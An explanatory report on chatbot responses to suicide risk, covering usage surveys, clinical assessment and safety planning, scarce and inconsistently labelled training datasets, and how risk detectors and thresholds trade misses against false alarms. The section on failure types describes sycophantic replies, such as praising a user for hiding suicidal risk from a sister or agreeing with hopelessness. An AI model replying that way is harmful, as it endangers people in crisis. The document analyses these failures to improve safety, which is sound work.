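# Chatbot failures on suicide risk: missed warning signs, incomplete help, harmful answers and the role of training data

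## What these chatbots are and what a sound response to suicide risk contains

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. People use chatbots for homework, cooking and office work, and many also turn to them when they feel low. Some disclose suicidal ideation, or thoughts of ending one's life, which ranges from a passing wish to be dead to a definite plan. A disclosure is explicit when the person says outright that they are suicidal, and implicit when the only hint is in their circumstances, their tone or an odd request. Clinicians and computer scientists have tested how chatbots reply to both kinds of disclosure, and found that some replies miss the danger, give only part of the help the person needs, or make matters worse.

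Many young people ask chatbots for mental health advice. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. It found that 19.2% had ever asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, including 24.1% of those aged 18 to 21. Nearly two thirds of the users had told nobody. An earlier survey by much the same team, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025), put the overall share at 13.1% in February and March 2025. The wording of the question changed slightly between the surveys, so the increase may not be real. The proportion of users who sought advice at least monthly also fell from 65.5% to 42.8%, which means that monthly users made up between 8% and 9% of all young people both times.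 Any real growth therefore seems to be mostly among people who rarely ask for such advice.

Other surveys found similar rates. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 12% of Americans aged 13 to 17 reported getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) found that one in five adults under 30 reported getting emotional support from one.

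These figures cover emotional support in general. Figures on suicide usually come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced 800 million weekly users earlier that month, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. 0.15% of that is 1.2 million people.

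The user figure leaves out everyone who only hints at suicidal thoughts. OpenAI also says both numbers are initial estimates that may change materially, and because it counts disclosures with its own detection methods, it will tend to undercount the kinds those methods miss. Still, the numbers probably give the rough size of the base rate (the share of all messages or users that really show suicide risk), which is about five in every ten thousand messages.

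### Three kinds of chatbot

The oldest kind is the scripted app. Its designers write every reply in advance and set rules for which one appears when a user types a certain word or taps a certain button. A scripted app therefore cannot improvise a dangerous answer, but it responds poorly to messages its designers did not foresee. For example, someone who writes that they "won't be a bother much longer" may get a stock reply about feeling bothersome, or a request to rephrase.

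Companies make and market purpose-built mental health chatbots for emotional support or therapy exercises. Examples include Woebot, Wysa and Noah AI, according to *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026). Some of these chatbots have relied on scripts. Others write each reply afresh using a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue it and has then been trained further to answer as an assistant. Some combine the two, with scripted passages inside a freer conversation. A therapeutic purpose does not guarantee quality. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of 29 commercial apps in one test gave an adequate crisis response.

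General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, also run on language models, but their makers built them for any task. They are by far the most widely used and so, as Saltz and Leibowicz observe, have become the default "therapist" for many people in crisis. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which offer friendship or role-play, use similar technology.

The language model is only one part of a chatbot product. Another part may be a risk detector, which decides whether a message signals suicide risk. Saltz and Leibowicz describe how this worked at two companies in early 2026. Anthropic's Claude had a separate detector that displayed a banner with crisis information. Google's published approach for Gemini was that when a message looked highly likely to concern suicide or self-harm, it would redirect the user to crisis resources instead of continuing the conversation.

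### How a language model learns to reply

A language model contains a huge set of adjustable numbers, and training sets their values. The training program takes an example, has the model produce a guess, compares it with the right answer, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. It then does the same with the next example, an enormous number of times. Nobody needs to write a rule such as "if someone is giving away a pet, ask how they are". If a model behaves as if it had that rule, it is because examples shifted its numbers that way.

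A label is the judgment attached to a training example, such as "no risk" or "high risk", and often a person has to decide what it should be. One reader may label "I can't do this any more" as high risk, while another thinks it is about a job and labels it as no risk. Training moves the model towards the label even when the label is wrong, and labels for suicide risk are often poor.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage, needs no labels of this sort. Developers assemble a vast body of text, much of it from the web, and train the model to predict the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be a piece of a word). The word that actually comes next in the text serves as the correct answer. If the model gave that word probability *p*, its penalty is −log *p*, and training lowers the average penalty. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave the correct word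 a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. Whatever people have written about suicide in forums, novels and clinical manuals can enter at this stage, helpful or not, unless the developers filter it out. The resulting model continues text, so if it is given a despairing paragraph, it may well continue in the same despairing tone.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Post-training is the broader term for the later training, on example answers and ratings, that shapes how a language model behaves. For the ratings, people or other models score replies, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Post-training is where a developer can most directly teach a model how to answer someone in crisis. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with its 2025 update, some by writing ideal replies and others by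 rating the model's, though the company does not specify which of this material it trained on. Ratings can also teach a model to respond badly, because, as Saltz and Leibowicz point out, training on human feedback favours agreeable replies, and a model should not agree with someone who has concluded that life is pointless.

A company that builds a mental health chatbot on someone else's model may fine-tune that model or only add written instructions to the start of every conversation. These instructions influence the chatbot's replies but don't change the model's parameters.

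### What clinicians do

A clinician who suspects that someone is suicidal asks them directly. Studies have not found that asking plants the idea. A short training program called QPR (Question, Persuade, Refer) teaches lay people to ask whether a person is thinking of hurting themselves and has a plan, persuade them to accept help, and refer them to it. After asking, the clinician finds out what the thoughts are, whether the person has a plan and intends to act on it, and whether the means are within reach. Past attempts and self-harm are the strongest predictors of later suicide, but a chatbot seldom knows about them unless the user volunteers that history.

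To put the answers in order, many clinicians use the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which gives different services a common language for severity. Its section on ideation is a ladder with five rungs:

1. a wish to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up;
2. thoughts of killing oneself, without any particular method in mind;
3. such thoughts with a method in mind, but no intention of acting;
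4. some intention of acting, without a worked-out plan;
5. a plan, at least partly worked out, and the intention to carry it out.

A separate section covers behaviour, from preparations through interrupted and abandoned attempts to an actual attempt. In the short screening version, the interviewer asks everyone the first two questions, asks the next three only if the answer to the second is yes, and asks everyone about behaviour. Saltz and Leibowicz stress that someone can move towards crisis and back within a single conversation, so an answer from ten minutes ago may be out of date.

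The scale describes a person's present state, which is very different from predicting what they will do. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. Elbarbary and colleagues cite research in which methods based on risk factors alone predicted suicidal behaviour only slightly better than chance. That research did not test clinicians' judgment of patients they see in person, but it gives little reason to expect accurate forecasts from anyone. Some specialists doubt that risk levels should be assigned at all, because a "low-risk" patient may act on thoughts they never voiced and a "high-risk" one may suffer needless harm in the mental health system. Since clinicians cannot make reliable predictions, it is fairer to test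 chatbots on whether they recognise what a person has disclosed and respond well to it.

A good response begins with calming the person. The clinician acknowledges the pain and may lead a breathing or grounding exercise to turn attention back to the immediate surroundings. Acknowledging pain does not mean agreeing with the conclusions someone draws from it. If a patient feels like a burden, a skilled therapist might suggest looking at the evidence for that together.

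The two of them then write a safety plan, a short list of the person's warning signs, coping strategies, people they can turn to and emergency contacts. The plan also reduces access to means by putting distance between the person and anything they might use, perhaps with a relative's help. The last step is to connect the person to human care. In a warm handoff, the clinician does this personally instead of passing on a number. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety.

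A crisis resource is any route to human help, such as a crisis line, an emergency number or a named person. In the United States and Canada, anyone can call or text 988 at any hour. In the United Kingdom and Ireland, people can call Samaritans on 116 123. Giving such a number is part of a sound response, but it is not a safety plan. Some people avoid crisis lines because they fear a police visit or a forced hospital stay.

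There is no agreement on how much of this a chatbot should attempt. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), a safety test that clinicians and AI developers designed together, sets five requirements. The chatbot should detect possible risk, confirm it with clarifying questions, guide the person to human care, keep a supportive tone, and be open about the limits of AI without fuelling harmful behaviour. The five headings do not include safety planning or access to means. Companies also differ in their approach. Google's redirection keeps an unreliable chatbot out of a dangerous conversation, whereas OpenAI has its model offer empathy and grounding exercises alongside crisis lines. Saltz and Leibowicz lean towards OpenAI's approach because, they argue, cutting off a person in crisis amounts to abandoning them and may itself do harm. Their argument is persuasive only to the extent that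 the model can be trusted to handle the rest of the conversation safely.

### Three ways a reply can fail

A missed sign is a disclosure that the chatbot treats as an ordinary message. Suppose someone writes, "I'm clearing out my flat this week. Who would take a nine-year-old cat for good?" They may be moving abroad or preparing for suicide, and a chatbot that lists rehoming charities without asking any questions gives them no prompt to say which. One message like this is little evidence either way, and OpenAI acknowledges in a later post that the signals can be subtle, spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversation.

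Help is incomplete when a chatbot recognises the risk but leaves out part of a sound response. For example, a person writes "I keep wishing I wouldn't wake up", and the chatbot replies only with sympathy and a crisis number. Everything in that reply is correct, but the person has described the lowest level on the Columbia scale, and the chatbot has not asked whether they are at a higher level or whether anyone is with them.

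A harmful answer leaves the person worse off. It may supply dangerous information, agree with hopeless thoughts, or help with a task that brings someone closer to acting. Even a fairly mild message can prompt one. If a user who has been talking about suicide writes, "I've decided not to tell my sister how bad things are, she has enough on her plate", a reply that praises their thoughtfulness encourages them to hide the risk from someone who might have kept them safe.

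The bad training data that people often blame for all three failures would be a different problem in each case. A chatbot might miss the question about the cat because its training included too few examples of people disclosing suicidal thoughts indirectly. It might give only a crisis number because the example answers in its training did the same. It might praise someone for keeping a secret from their sister because ratings rewarded agreement, and in that case more examples of suicidal messages alone would not fix the problem.

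## Why training data on suicide risk is scarce and unreliable

A model that learns to recognize suicide risk from examples needs real, correctly labeled messages, some from people at risk and far more from people who are not. Few researchers have such data. Most real disclosures are scattered among thousands of ordinary messages or kept in confidential records. When researchers do find some, the label is often one person's interpretation of a few lines written by a stranger.

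### Why real examples are hard to get

Disclosures of suicide risk are rare. At OpenAI's base rate of 0.05%, a team that picks messages at random has to label about two million of them (1,000 ÷ 0.0005) to find 1,000 that show risk. *RSD-15K* (Zheng, Tao and Zhou, 2025) reports a quota of 500 Reddit posts a day for each labeller. At that pace, one person would need 4,000 working days, or about sixteen years, to label two million messages. Chat messages are shorter than Reddit posts, but even at five times the speed the job would take about three years.

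Teams therefore search for likely messages first and label only those. Long, Cabral and colleagues (2022), in *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of Suicide Ideation Detection using Deep Learning*, rebuilt an earlier Twitter dataset this way. They collected 1.6 million tweets, filtered them for phrases such as "tired of living" and "better off without me", and labelled 660, of which 103 were strongly concerning. Filtering saves years of work, but it excludes messages that hint at suicide without using a listed phrase, such as the question about rehoming a cat.

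Disclosures are much more common in the files of crisis lines, hospitals and coroners, which are confidential. *Keyphrase Generative Representation of Youth Crisis Conversations Beyond Static Taxonomies* (2026) draws on 703,975 text conversations with Kids Help Phone, a Canadian crisis service. That is many times the size of any dataset described below, but the researchers needed approval from a university ethics board and a data use agreement to use it. The United States keeps a national database of violent deaths, and according to *A Multi-Stage Large Language Model Framework for Extracting Suicide-Related Social Determinants* (2025), only researchers who meet eligibility and security requirements can use the restricted version, because its details might identify the victims. American health privacy law protects a dead person's identifiable information for 50 years, as *Characterizing Online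 Activities Contributing to Suicide Mortality among Youth* (2025) points out, and there is no formal way to obtain consent from people who have died or from their next of kin. Asking living people for consent is also awkward, because a request to reuse the conversation for research may put off someone who texts a crisis line for help.

Stigma makes all of this worse. Long and colleagues say it causes the privacy concerns that lead most teams to collect and label their own data and not share it. Stigma probably also reduces how much data exists, since people who are too ashamed to tell anyone leave no text to collect. When teams do share, they set conditions. For *PsyGUARD*, Qiu, Ma and Lan (2024) require outside researchers to prove their identity and employment, explain their purpose, obtain ethics approval and sign a nondisclosure agreement, and companies to buy or negotiate a licence.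 Such rules protect people who never agreed to become training examples, but they also limit how many outsiders can check the labels.

Data on suicide risk was already scarce in 2019, when Ji, Pan and colleagues noted in *Suicidal Ideation Detection* how few benchmarks existed. For *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media*, Puspo, Bucur and colleagues (2026) searched for text datasets from sources other than social media and found 45, of which 11 dealt with suicide. The collection even includes song lyrics and poems by artists who killed themselves.

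### What Reddit posts distort

r/SuicideWatch is a public Reddit forum for people who are thinking about suicide. Its posts are plentiful, anonymous and free to read, so many English-language datasets use them.

The best-known early dataset is the University of Maryland's, which Shing, Nair and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings*. Experts and crowd workers judged each user's risk, and a statistical model then combined their conflicting answers into one consensus label, according to the university's page for the *UMD Reddit Suicidality Dataset*. Long and colleagues wanted labels for single posts, so they copied each user's label onto everything that user had written on the forum. A thank-you note from a "severe" user would therefore count as a severe-risk post. Of their 1,105 posts, 58% are labelled "severe" and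 18% "no risk", whereas about 99.95% of ChatGPT messages show no sign of risk.

Later datasets mostly label single posts at four levels: indicator, ideation, behaviour and attempt. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Suicide Detection on Social Media* (Nguyen and Pham, 2024) describes 500 such posts from a 2024 research challenge. Zheng and colleagues labelled another 14,613 posts from the same original Reddit download. For *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media* (2025), Yang, Leonard and colleagues took the challenge's labelled and unlabelled posts and added 899 of their own. Because of this shared source, the three datasets are much less independent than they look. The newest dataset, from *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026), contains 516 posts gathered by hand in May 2026.

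| Dataset | Posts | Lowest label | Highest label | What earns the highest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland set, version of Long and colleagues | 1,105 | 18% | 58% | The user seems at severe risk overall |
| 2024 challenge set, in Nguyen and Pham | 500 | 26% | 8% | A past attempt |
| Zheng and colleagues | 14,613 | 32% | 6% | A past attempt, whatever the person feels now |
| Yang and colleagues | 2,999 | 28% | 9% | A past attempt |
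| Krishnan and colleagues | 516 | 25% | 41% | A past or imminent attempt, or an acute crisis |

The share of posts with the highest label ranges from 6% to 58% across datasets, but little of that variation reflects differences between the people who wrote them. Krishnan and colleagues deliberately kept more posts from levels that had too few, and they warn that their proportions do not represent the forum as a whole. They also count a goodbye message as an "attempt", while narrower definitions do not. Under Zheng and colleagues' rules, someone who survived an attempt years ago and is now glad to be alive is also labeled "attempt". Nguyen and Pham used a language model to label extra posts and had it move such people to "ideation", a lower level. A developer who pooled these datasets because their labels have the same names would train a model on contradictory labels.

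The bottom of the scale matters more for missed warning signs. In the challenge set, a post gets the lowest label if it contains "no explicit expression concerning suicide". An implicit disclosure therefore gets the same label as a post from someone at no risk, and a model trained on these labels learns to ignore hints. *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (Hasan, 2026) has a similar gap in a much larger collection of 37,821 posts. It defines "suicidal" as an overt intention, a past attempt or a concrete plan, and "non-suicidal" as casual conversation or public matters, so a post that only hints at suicide fits neither definition clearly. Some of the comparison posts come from forums on social anxiety and bipolar disorder, which are hard to tell apart from r/SuicideWatch, but others come from a forum on geopolitics, and a model can sort those correctly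 by topic alone.

### What hospital notes distort

Hospital notes seem more trustworthy, because a clinician who met the patient wrote them. *Before the Labels* (Garg, Rao and colleagues, 2026) examined that assumption using ScAN, a 2022 dataset from a Boston hospital. ScAN contains 12,759 notes on 669 patients, with labels on passages about suicide attempts or suicidal ideation.

ScAN selects patients by diagnosis codes for suicide and overdose. By one estimate, such codes capture about 19% of suicide attempts and 3% of suicidal ideation, so the patients are mostly those whose risk staff had already recognised and recorded. One trained person labelled all the notes. A physician independently reviewed 330 of them, or 2.6%, and the physician's label was used wherever the two disagreed. The other notes have no second opinion from which to estimate an error rate.

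The labeller could mark a passage about self-harm as "unsure" when the notes did not make clear whether the patient had meant to die. In Garg and colleagues' analysis, 2,237 passages carry this label. But the detection system built alongside the ScAN dataset merged "unsure" with "negative". A model trained on the merged labels learns to give the same answer for a patient whose doctors could not tell whether it was a suicide attempt and for a patient who certainly had not attempted suicide.

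Labels may also confuse past suicidal thoughts with current ones. Of the 897 passages labelled as present ideation, about 250 (27.8%) contain words that refer to the patient's past. A line such as "long history of suicidal thoughts, last admitted nine years ago" could end up with the same label as "says she wants to die tonight". These labels aren't necessarily wrong, since a note can mention both an old episode and a current one, and Garg and colleagues don't claim that they are. They expect a detector trained on ScAN to flag old history as a current crisis too often, but they did not train one to test this.

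Clinical notes are also a poor match for chatbot conversations. Clinicians use shorthand such as "pt denies SI" (the patient denies suicidal ideation), which people don't use when they talk to a chatbot.

### Counselling messages and crisis calls

Qiu and colleagues built a dataset, PsySUICIDE, that is closer to what chatbot users write. It has 14,800 Chinese messages averaging 30 characters, including 3,000 from real sessions with counsellors and 4,000 from real conversations between people and machines. About a fifth of the labels indicate suicidal thoughts or actions, which is still hundreds of times OpenAI's base rate. But most of the messages concern something else, as they would in a real chat.

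Only 22 messages carry the finer-grained label for preparatory acts, the steps someone takes towards an attempt. Qiu and colleagues set aside a tenth of the data for testing, which leaves about two examples to test whether a detector can recognise preparation. They conclude that people often do not disclose such steps. That may be right, but the labellers also saw each message by itself, so they may have missed acts that look like preparation only in the context of earlier messages, such as giving away a pet.

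*SuiChat-CN* (2026), a dataset of Chinese group chats, is one of several newer attempts to restore context, and it describes existing collections as mostly isolated posts. *SAGE* (2026) uses transcripts from a national charity whose volunteers tagged conversations for suicidal ideation. The volunteers could draw on the whole exchange, but a tag on a 40-minute chat does not show which message first revealed the risk, and a chatbot has to respond to that message when it arrives. *Speech-based Psychological Crisis Assessment using LLMs* (2026) has about 100 hours of recordings from a Chinese hotline, labelled by two experts, but these cover only 154 calls. Some teams use messages generated by a language model instead of real ones, as in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025).

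### How far labellers agree

When two people label the same messages, the percentage on which they agree can be very misleading. Suppose they sort 100 messages into "risk" and "no risk". Each marks ten as risk, and six of those are the same messages. They agree on those six and on 86 harmless ones, so their agreement is 92%. But if both had chosen their ten blindly, they would still have agreed on about 82 (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82), nearly all of them harmless. Kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

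κ = (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 0 means agreement is at chance level, and 1 means it is perfect. In this example, at least one of the two people saw risk in 14 messages, but both saw it in only six.

Yang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.56 for their Reddit posts. Four undergraduates and a faculty member, all from computer science, labelled the posts. The example does not apply exactly, because the labellers chose from four levels and the study used a version of kappa for more than two people, but this much disagreement means that many of the labels could easily have been different.

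Training and clearer rules improve agreement between labellers. Qiu and colleagues' three labellers, all psychology students, scored between 0.51 and 0.57 on their first batches. After the team discussed the disagreements and revised the categories, they scored between 0.74 and 0.82 on the next five. But for the main body of the data, the team returned any batch below 0.6 to the labellers until it passed, which partly guaranteed a respectable score there. Zheng and colleagues report 0.72 for only the 30% of posts that all three of their labellers read. Only one person labelled each of the other 10,229 posts, at roughly one a minute over an eight-hour day.

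Expert labelling only partly solves the problem, because experts' time is expensive. *CRADLE Bench* (2025) employed four mental health professionals and had two of them label each item for the first three of ten rounds, then switched to one. Krishnan and colleagues report kappas of 0.94 to 0.96 between psychiatrists, but they checked only 20 posts and used a version of kappa that penalises near misses lightly. Each pair of psychiatrists disagreed on two or three of the 20, and one psychiatrist alone labelled the other 496. The highest figure, 0.99, comes from two clinicians who labelled the 1,800 invented messages in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*. Messages that a language model wrote to fit a category are probably much easier to sort than messages from real people.

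Clinicians also disagree about what a chatbot should say back. When OpenAI had them judge whether replies to sensitive messages were desirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Kappa, which corrects for this, would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if they rejected half the replies, and lower if the split were less even. Developers can use ratings like these in post-training, so the uncertainty can affect chatbots' replies as well as risk detectors.

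Even perfect agreement would only mean that people read a text in the same way. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that their psychiatrist had only one post to go on, with no interview, no history and no knowledge of what happened to the writer afterwards. A detector that reproduced every label would be useful because it would judge posts as that psychiatrist does, but it could still be wrong about who was in danger.

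### Which topics and people are missing

These datasets often have the fewest examples of the categories that require the most careful judgment. PsySUICIDE has almost no examples of preparation for suicide. In Krishnan and colleagues' dataset, passive ideation, such as a wish not to exist, falls in the smallest class, which has 54 posts compared with 212 for "attempt". Class imbalance, in which some kinds of examples are far rarer than others, gives a model little to learn from at the lower levels of the Columbia scale, where there may be the most time to help.

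Most of the datasets are also in English or Chinese. Of those that Puspo and colleagues found, 62% are in English and 18% in Chinese, and none are in what they call low-resource languages, those with little digital text to train on. They searched in English, so they may have missed some. *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (2026) lists a Thai suicide dataset of 2,200 tweets without expert labels and a Portuguese one of 3,700 tweets. *The methodology of Constructing the Large-Scale Dataset* (Buyanov, Yaskova and colleagues, 2026) has since added a large Russian collection, which covers "anti-suicidal" signals as well as signs of risk.

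Within a language, it is often impossible to tell which groups a dataset leaves out, for example because Reddit users are anonymous. ScAN does record demographics. Its patients are 70% White and 92% English-speaking, and no other racial or ethnic group accounts for more than 22 admissions. Garg and colleagues consider that too few for most comparisons between groups. A detector could therefore work badly for Black or Asian patients, and a test on ScAN would probably not reveal it.

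### What chatbot makers disclose

These are all research datasets, and it is rarely possible to tell whether a commercial chatbot was trained on any of them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they reveal about their models. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, although both the questions and the list of companies had changed. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. Of the six companies in all three editions of the index, OpenAI came second to last and Meta last.

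The shortage of real messages is much worse for outsiders than for the companies. If its estimates are right, OpenAI receives more disclosures in days than academic researchers have labelled in years. But it still has to find them, label them well and decide how it can use them without violating users' privacy. In its account of the October 2025 update, OpenAI says it uses data from real conversations to understand where risks arise, but does not say whether it trained on any of them.

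## How risk detectors work and why they miss messages

Developers use labelled messages like these to build and test risk detectors. When a detector flags a risk, the product may display a banner with a crisis line, put the chatbot into a more cautious mode or block a reply. Some detectors also check the chatbot's replies. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes classifiers that block replies that go against the model's safety training.

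### One message, four detectors

Suppose a user writes, "lol guess im done being alvie. dont worry about me after sunday". A friend would probably call them straight away, but a chatbot's response depends on its type of detector.

The simplest risk detector is a keyword list, which raises an alarm if a message contains a phrase such as "kill myself" or "want to die". It misses this message because the user chose other words and misspelled the important one. The designers can add "alvie", and slang such as "unalive", but they will never think of every variant. Shorter entries catch more messages but raise more false alarms, since "alive" also matches a message about a grandmother who is still alive at ninety. A list also ignores the words around a match, so "I don't want to die, I'm just tired" and "this spreadsheet makes me want to die" both raise an alarm.

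*Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention of mental health* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes a list of 275 words and phrases that Cerebral, an American online mental health company, used to screen patients' messages to their clinicians. In October 2022, the list missed at least four crisis messages because it lacked phrases such as "tired of being alive" and "not exist". Only 5.4% of the messages that matched were crises, so Cerebral used the list only as a first filter and passed the matches to a second detector.

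An intent matcher, common in scripted apps, compares the whole message with stored phrasings. Designers write a few dozen for each thing a user might want to say, such as "I can't sleep" or "I want to hurt myself". The program finds the phrasing most similar to the message and sends the reply that goes with it. If nothing is similar enough, it sends a stock fallback such as "Sorry, I didn't get that. Could you put it another way?" The example message hints at suicide, but the words "dont worry" might match phrasings about anxiety and bring up a breathing exercise. Otherwise the user gets the fallback.

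*Perceptions and Opinions of Patients About Mental Health Chatbots* (Abd-Alrazaq, Alajlani and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 37 studies, 32 of which used chatbots that followed fixed rules. Users in some of the studies said the chatbots did not understand misspelled words or answers the designers had not expected.

A classifier trained on labelled examples gives each message a score between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold. In logistic regression, which Cerebral's second detector uses, training gives each word or short phrase a weight. The program adds the weights of the words and phrases in a message to a constant, then turns the total, *z*, into a score with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z).

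Suppose the constant is −4, "done being" has a weight of 1.5, "alive" has 2, "lol" has −1 and "dont worry" has −0.5. With "alive" spelled correctly, the message totals −2 and scores 0.12. But if "alvie" never appeared in training, it has no weight, so the total is −4 and the score is 0.02. With a threshold of 0.05, the classifier flags the correctly spelled message but misses the one with the typo. The "lol" also lowers the score, because most people who write it are fine. This kind of classifier can handle simple negation, since "not suicidal" can have its own weight, but it would probably misclassify "I told my doctor I wasn't suicidal, which was a lie".

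Newer classifiers often start from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a whole message. Messages with similar meanings get similar numbers, so spelling matters much less.

Finally, a language model can judge the message, either as a separate step or while it writes the reply. It will usually interpret "alvie" correctly and may detect the risk despite the joke, but it can still take "after sunday" to mean a holiday. Its judgment also depends on how its instructions define risk. Krishnan and colleagues tested this on their 516 Reddit posts using macro F1, a score that weights the four severity levels equally and is 1 for a perfect detector. OpenAI's general moderation filter scored 0.395. It separated the two lower levels from the two higher ones fairly well but put too many posts at the highest level. A language model given a clinician's definitions of the four levels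 scored 0.562.

That is a clear improvement, but the models still assign many posts the wrong level. The psychiatrist who wrote the definitions also labelled the posts, which gives that prompt an advantage. Asking models to reason before answering made them worse on these long, messy posts but better on short statements written by clinicians, so developers can't assume that extra reasoning will help.

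The designs overlap. Anthropic, for example, builds its classifiers by prompting or fine-tuning Claude models. Smaller trained classifiers are also still useful. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a language model that sorts content according to a written policy. In a technical report on it, OpenAI says that the model can be slow and expensive to run, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still do better. Few suicide datasets have that many labels, even of low quality.

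### Why most alarms are false

Accuracy, the share of all messages that a detector judges correctly, is a nearly useless measure when so few messages show suicide risk. If 0.05% of messages show risk, a detector that always answers "no risk" is 99.95% accurate but misses every one of those messages.

This class imbalance also affects training. Under the −log *p* rule, a detector that gives every message a risk of 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.69, while one that gives every message a risk of 0.0005 has an average penalty of about 0.004. Training can therefore remove more than 99% of the penalty without teaching the detector to tell any two messages apart, and learning to do so can lower the penalty by at most about another 0.004.

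Two other measures are more informative. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of risky messages that a detector catches, and specificity, *c*, is the share of harmless ones it leaves alone. The detector that always answers "no risk" has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. If *p* is the base rate, then

share of alarms that are correct = sp ÷ (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p))

The numerator is the share of all messages that are risky and raise an alarm, and the denominator adds the share that are harmless but also raise one.

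If 500 of a million messages show risk, a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 catches 450 and misses 50. If its specificity is 0.99, it also raises 9,995 false alarms, so only 4.3% of its alarms are correct. Raising the specificity to 0.999 cuts false alarms by 90%, to about 1,000, and 31% of alarms are then correct. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

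Real filters vary far more than this. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset for Identifying Mental Health* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compared three of them on 1,800 invented messages, half of which described a crisis. More than half of the messages contained spelling, grammar or punctuation errors, and 8.6% of the crisis messages used slang or coded language. OpenAI's moderation filter had a specificity of 0.999 but a sensitivity of 0.419, so it missed 523 of the 900 crisis messages. NVIDIA's filter scored about 0.76 on both measures. A filter from Verily, a health technology company that employs eight of the study's nine authors, had a sensitivity of 0.990 and a specificity of 0.992.

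If 2% of messages were crises, 90% of the alarms from OpenAI's filter would be correct, compared with 72% for Verily's and 6% for NVIDIA's. At ChatGPT's base rate, the shares would be about 17%, 6% and 0.2%. OpenAI's filter has the highest share of correct alarms even though it missed more than half of the crises, so reports should always give this share together with the sensitivity, the proportion of crises a filter detects.

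The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI's filter because the crises included neglect and psychosis, which it was not designed to flag. On 794 messages from another dataset, about suicide and self-harm, its sensitivity was 0.882, but its specificity fell to 0.899 and Verily's fell to 0.859. With those figures, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be correct at ChatGPT's base rate. Ordinary chat is probably easier to classify correctly than the harmless messages in that dataset, so the true share of correct alarms may be higher. Still, specificity on one collection of messages is clearly a poor predictor of specificity on another.

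### Choosing a threshold

A developer can change the balance between misses and false alarms by moving the threshold. The table shows possible results for an imaginary classifier that screens a million messages at a base rate of 0.05%.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.98 | 0.97 | 490 | 10 | 29,985 | 1.6% |
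| Middle | 0.90 | 0.99 | 450 | 50 | 9,995 | 4.3% |
| High | 0.70 | 0.999 | 350 | 150 | about 1,000 | 26% |

Going from the middle row to the bottom one prevents about 9,000 false alarms but misses messages from 100 more people. Only a better classifier could reach the higher specificity while keeping the sensitivity at 0.90.

The right threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Swaminathan and colleagues asked six people, including clinicians, business leaders and data scientists, how many false alarms they would review to avoid one miss. After discussing their answers, the group settled on 20. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a message has a probability *q* of being a crisis, the expected harm is 20*q* from ignoring it and 1 − *q* from flagging it. Flagging is therefore better when *q* is above 1 ÷ 21, or about 0.048. The final threshold was lower, at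 0.01.

This worked well at Cerebral. In October 2022 the classifier caught about 97% of the crisis messages that the keyword list passed to it, and about two thirds of its alarms were correct. Staff could easily check the false alarms, which numbered fewer than ten a day. Patients in crisis had previously waited more than nine hours on average for a response, but specialists now typically saw their messages within about ten minutes. The 97% figure may be slightly too high, because a missed crisis counted only if someone at the company noticed it by other means.

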